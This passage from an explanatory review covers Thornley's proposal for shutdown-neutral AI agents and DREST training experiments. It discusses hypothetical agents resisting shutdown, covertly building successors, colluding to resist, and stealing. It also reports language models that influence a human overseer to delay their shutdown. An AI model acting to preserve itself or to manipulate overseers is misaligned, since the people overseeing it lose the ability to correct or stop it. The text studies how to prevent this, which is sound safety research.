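Neutrality doesn't rule out resisting shutdown when that requires no sacrifice. A very persuasive system might have two equally useful ways to finish a sentence, one of which would make its user more reluctant to press the shutdown button. Thornley replies that the agent has no preference between the two endings, so over many such sentences it won't reliably delay shutdown. An agent might also block the button by accident, perhaps by building a factory on top of it because that is the best site. Thornley suggests creating several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

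The agent's beliefs can cause more trouble. For example, a paperclip-making agent might think that resisting shutdown and surviving would show that it was powerful enough to make far more paperclips.

| Option | Paperclips given early shutdown | Paperclips given late shutdown | Probability of late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Resist with many resources | 0 | 10 | 90% |
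| Resist with few resources | 0 | 11 | 10.01% |

Neutrality no longer favours allowing shutdown, since resisting is better given that shutdown happens late. But Thornley points out that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent therefore prefers a feeble attempt to a serious one, so it hardly changes its chance of survival. Thornley also expects that allowing shutdown and surviving anyway would often be better news, since it would suggest that people were willing to let the agent carry on.

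A commenter on the 2024 post described a case that is harder to dismiss, in which an agent that wants paperclips even after its own shutdown considers building a successor. If people find out, they will fight the successor. Given that the agent survives long enough to finish, secrecy makes the successor more likely to succeed, so building it openly doesn't timestep-dominate building it in secret. Thornley again replied that working openly without being shut down would suggest that people were willing to cooperate. The commenter answered that the agent's behaviour would then depend on its beliefs about very strange situations that training would never include, in which people watch it do something terrible and leave it running.

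Thornley said that expected-utility maximisers are in much the same position, because they too have to consider unlikely possibilities. But an expected-utility maximiser gives an unlikely length little weight, while an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ gives each length the same weight however unlikely its actions make it. A mistaken belief about what would happen if the agent survived, when survival is improbable, can therefore influence a neutral agent much more. Thornley's better reply is that training will probably teach agents a simple habit of not giving anything up to change the time of shutdown, and that they may rely on this habit in practice.

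Thornley concedes that POST by itself doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown. He finds some reassurance in how easy software is to copy, since an exact copy of a neutral agent is also neutral, while making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require a training process that people could watch for. A neutral agent also won't give up resources to hide its actions just to avoid shutdown. He gives a similar answer to the worry that two agents might pay each other to resist. Neither would give up resources to conceal the deal, and if people shut one of them down, the other would stop being paid.

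### Recklessness and the cost of neutrality

Because neutral agents ignore how their actions affect the chance of shutdown, they can be reckless. Suppose an agent cares only about its user's bank balance. It can work for $1, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it avoids early shutdown, it makes another $100 either way. Working has an expected value of $100, and stealing has an expected value of $3. But stealing brings in a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so a neutral agent steals.

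Thornley argues in the 2024 post that any agent that lets people shut it down must be reckless in this way. In a parallel case, disabling the shutdown button takes the place of working, and getting on with the job takes the place of stealing. The sums and probabilities can be the same, but now we want the agent to choose the option that makes early shutdown likely. If it cares only about money and the time of shutdown, it can't choose as we want in both cases. The remedy is to shut down an agent that steals, which it will allow, and retrain it to dislike stealing. So people may get many attempts at giving an agent good goals, as long as they make it neutral on the first attempt. How acceptable this is depends on how much damage the agent can do before they stop it.

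Neutral agents can still avoid some dangers. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a robot wrecked by a car may not be shut down until much later. A robot about to cross a road can therefore compare a trajectory in which it is wrecked with one of the same length in which it waits for the traffic to pass, and prefer to wait.

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful, and compares their reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. On that argument, you shouldn't pay because you will be richer if you haven't, whether or not you go to jail. The argument fails because paying keeps you out of jail. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can given each length of life, but ignores its ability to get a longer one. Thorstad considers the kind of agent that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained, in a game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses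 a button that adds three more. The agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, even though it could collect more coins in the long one. The loss can be made arbitrarily large by increasing the value of the later coins.

Thornley had answered the charge of bad reasoning with a similar example, in which someone refuses to pay $10 for protection and then finds their windshield smashed. That person made a mistake because they would rather have paid and kept the windshield. A POST-agent doesn't make this mistake, because it doesn't prefer a long life with more coins to a short one with fewer.

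This doesn't answer the objection about cost. People who want the work to continue can usually leave the agent running, but the agent may see a good reason to continue that they have missed, such as a medical experiment that needs one more day. If the only benefit of telling them would be a later shutdown, a neutral agent won't give up anything to tell them unless its designers have given it another reason to.

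## Training agents to have preferential gaps

Ordinary training discourages the preferences Thornley wants agents to have. An agent that earns more reward by running longer learns to prefer running longer. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues proposed a reward scheme that favors agents with no such preference, and tested it on simple agents. The study appeared in a journal in December 2025.

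### How DREST works

The scheme is called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DREST. The agent plays a series of rounds of the same short game. In each round it can let the game end at the default time or press a button that delays the end. The reward for collecting a coin worth c in round i is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here m is the most the agent could have collected in a game of the length it chose, so c/m measures how well it did given that length. N is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the agent had spread its choices evenly, it would have chosen each length (i − 1)/k times so far. The first factor is therefore below 1 for a length the agent has chosen more often than that, and above 1 for a length it has chosen less often.

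Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always collects the best coins it can, so that c/m is 1.

| Round | Reward for a long game | Reward for a short game | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Long |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 | Long |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.11 | Short |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.05 | Long |

Four long games would earn 3.70 in total, while alternating between long and short would earn 4.11. But the agent can't alternate, because it doesn't observe which round it is in or what it chose before. It does best by choosing at random, which earns 4.01 on average if both lengths are equally likely. Over 64 rounds, an agent that always chose the long game would earn about 19, and one that chose each length with equal probability would earn about 67. Missing the best coin lowers the reward whichever length the agent chooses, so it also learns to play each game well. Thornley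 and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises expected reward over two or more rounds both chooses lengths at random and plays each game well.

### The first gridworlds

The agents in the first study moved around small grids containing coins and a button. In the main grid, the game lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed the button. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in the short game and 3 in the long one. The researchers trained ten agents with DREST and ten "default" agents whose reward was simply the value of the coins they collected. Each agent played 131,072 rounds. The study used two measures:

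- *Usefulness* is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, counting only coins available in a game of the length it chose.
- *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 1 if they are equally likely, 0 if the agent always chooses the same one, and about 0.5 if it chooses one of them 89% of the time.

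(This neutrality score measures random choice, unlike the Neutrality condition in the previous section, which concerns paying to change the time of shutdown.)

The default agents nearly always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3. The DREST agents pressed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. They scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while the default agents scored 0.20 and 0.94. Both groups learned to collect coins about equally quickly.

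The usefulness measure leaves out the loss that Thorstad objects to. In this grid, a perfect default agent collects 3 and a perfect DREST agent collects 2.5 on average, yet both have a usefulness of 1. Thornley and colleagues chose the measure because an agent that maximised its total coins would have to prefer the long game.

Outside such games, designers may not know the most an agent could achieve at each length, in which case they can't calculate m. The researchers therefore also trained agents without dividing by m, in a grid where one coin was worth 1 and the other was worth from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. They argue that even choosing randomly with unequal probabilities would be enough, because an agent willing to do so has no reason to sacrifice anything to shift the probabilities further.

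### Unseen situations

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect carries over to situations that agents haven't met in training. They trained neural networks on 976 grids, using two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with new designs. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of such games. The coins were worth at most 25 in training and between 30 and 55 in the test.

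A June 2026 revision of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* used two larger language models and replaced the coins with scores for tasks such as writing a policy memo. It tested the models on kinds of task absent from training and compared them with the same models before DREST training.

| Agent, tested on unseen cases | Usefulness without DREST | Usefulness with DREST | Neutrality without DREST | Neutrality with DREST |
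|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

After a shorter training run on only the 34 basic grid designs, PPO agents scored 0.52 for neutrality on unseen grids. Adding rotated, reflected and shifted copies to the training set raised this to 0.81. The researchers were surprised that DREST agents were also more useful than default agents on unseen grids, and suspect that choosing at random stops agents from memorising their training grids. Higher usefulness scores don't mean that DREST agents collected more coins, because the measure ignores the coins an agent could have had by choosing a longer game.

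Shutdown behavior depends on whether an agent will give up reward to change its chances of running for longer. In the April version, Llama-3.2-3B could influence a human overseer to make late shutdown more likely, but this meant collecting fewer coins whether shutdown came early or late. The default model did this in 91% of cases and the DREST model in 47%. The 47% is hard to interpret because a model that had only learned to answer at random would score about the same.

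The June revision has a better test. In one example, a model drafting a speech has a 60% chance of early shutdown, which would give it a score of 4, and a 40% chance of late shutdown, which would give it a 9. It can spend time raising the chance of late shutdown to 70%, but this would lower the scores to 3 and 8. Its expected score would rise from 6 to 6.5, although it would do worse whether shutdown came early or late. DREST training lowered the average probability of choosing to interfere from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. More randomness alone would have moved both figures towards 50%.

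An agent that fully satisfied the Neutrality condition would never interfere in these cases, but it would interfere if doing so raised its score at every length. Qwen showed this pattern in a control test, but Llama was reluctant to interfere even then. Llama may have learned to leave its shutdown time alone. Designers might welcome that, but it is different from not caring about the shutdown time.

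### What random choice shows

These studies count random choice as a lack of preference, but an indifferent agent may also choose at random. Telling indifference from a preferential gap requires a sweetening test.

The first study made the comparisons needed to distinguish a preferential gap from indifference, but it split them between separately trained agents. In one grid, agents chose at random between a short game with a coin worth 1 and a long game with a coin worth 1. In another, agents chose at random between a short game with a coin worth 1 and a long game with a coin worth 2, although they always took the 2 over the 1 within the long game. No indifferent agent would make all of these choices. Thornley and colleagues could only predict that one agent trained on both grids would behave the same way.

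The language model in the April study comes closer to passing the test, although the study doesn't present the result that way. The coin values varied, so the model could face a choice between a coin worth 40 in a short game and one worth 41 in a long game, and elsewhere between 40 and 55. If it were indifferent in the first choice, it would always take the 55 in the second. Its neutrality score averaged 0.97 over a thousand such choices, so improvements of this size can rarely have determined what it chose. It also took the more valuable coin every time within the length it had chosen, so it behaved like an agent with a preferential gap.

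It could also come from a model that picks a complete ranking at random each time, sometimes favouring long games and sometimes short ones. Gambles help to separate these explanations. A model with an even chance of favouring long games would pay for a later shutdown about half the time, if those rankings put enough weight on length. The actual rates, 30% and 23%, are lower. This is some evidence for a gap, though Llama's figure is less informative because it generally tends not to interfere.

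None of the reported experiments tests the sequences of choices in which trammelling would appear. Agents in DREST play a series of rounds without remembering what they turned down in earlier ones. A suitable test would let an agent give up a long game worth 3 for a short one, then unexpectedly offer to swap the short game for a long one worth 2. The rules that protect agents from money pumps would require it to refuse, but an agent without memory could accept. Adding memory to the training isn't simple, because an agent that could see its earlier choices would earn more by alternating than by choosing at random. DREST would then no longer teach it to choose randomly.

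The experiments also don't show whether the gaps would last if developers continued training with an ordinary reward, or if an agent got the chance to change its own preferences.

### Whether language models' preferences grow more complete

DREST has to overcome a model's existing preferences. Before DREST training, Qwen3-8B chose the longer task 99.5% of the time. There is evidence that larger models are more decisive, which would fit the prediction that capable systems have complete preferences.

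In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders. Larger models chose the same outcome more consistently, which the researchers took as a sign that preferences become more complete as models grow. In the largest models, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. A single utility function with some random noise also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. The researchers cautioned that decisiveness alone doesn't show whether preferences are coherent or arbitrary.

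Mazeika and colleagues' method cannot record a preferential gap. Some models answered "A" to certain questions whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues averaged these answers to 50–50 and read them as indifference, which made the utility function fit better. The better fit supports the view that the models had no preference in those cases, but a gap would also produce 50–50 answers. The two groups also define preference differently. If a model picks one option seven times out of ten, Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a noisy preference, while Thornley and colleagues say the model has no preference.

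If a single utility function predicts a model's choices well, that is evidence against large preferential gaps being common, unless the model settles them by a fixed rule. If many improvements to an option still left the model choosing at random, the function would often predict its choices wrongly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), such functions predicted 94% of new choices by seven recent models, although the paper also found a mismatch between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) again found, for choices between tasks, that coherence and strength of preference rise with capability.

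But a decisive answer doesn't always express a preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found near-perfect completeness in most of the models it tested, but some of them didn't treat two identical investment portfolios alike. Most of the openly available models favoured whichever option came first.

Models also look less decisive when they don't have to choose. When asked about their values, the 24 models in *Mind the Gap* (2026) could answer that two values were equal or that the choice depended on the situation, and they gave such answers between 48% and 100% of the time. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o ranked the lives of people from different countries when it had no neutral option, much as in *Utility Engineering*, but valued them equally when it had one. "Equal" suggests indifference rather than a preferential gap, and "depends" may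 be a request for more information. Models' answers may also be a poor guide to whether they have such gaps. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models sets of preferences that left some options incomparable, and they almost never recognised this when comparing bundles of options.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran the nearest thing to a sweetening test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose a better version of an outcome at least as often as a worse one.

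| Model | All seven versions in order, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning made every model more coherent, but the largest model was less coherent than the mid-sized one. This casts doubt on the idea that coherence rises steadily with scale, though the test doesn't measure completeness directly. A preferential gap would appear as a flat stretch in the results, where the model keeps choosing at random even after an option improves several times. A perfectly flat stretch passes the test, but a chance dip of only a few answers makes it fail, so a model's score doesn't show whether it has preferential gaps or is really inconsistent.

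In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) offer another explanation for inconsistent choices. They studied seven models on four tasks and found patterns that random noise around one ranking couldn't explain. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better, as if each answer came from a ranking drawn at random. On moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, the effective number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. These rankings may not represent competing values, because it also took nearly five to explain one model's answers about which of two cities has more people.

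Such a mixture resembles Wentworth's committee, except that a randomly chosen member decides each time and nobody has a veto. In single choices it can look like a preferential gap, but it doesn't protect the agent from money pumps. In the single-souring pump, a holidaymaker who was equally likely to favour the mountains or the sea at each step would run the same risk as one who settled each gap by tossing a coin.
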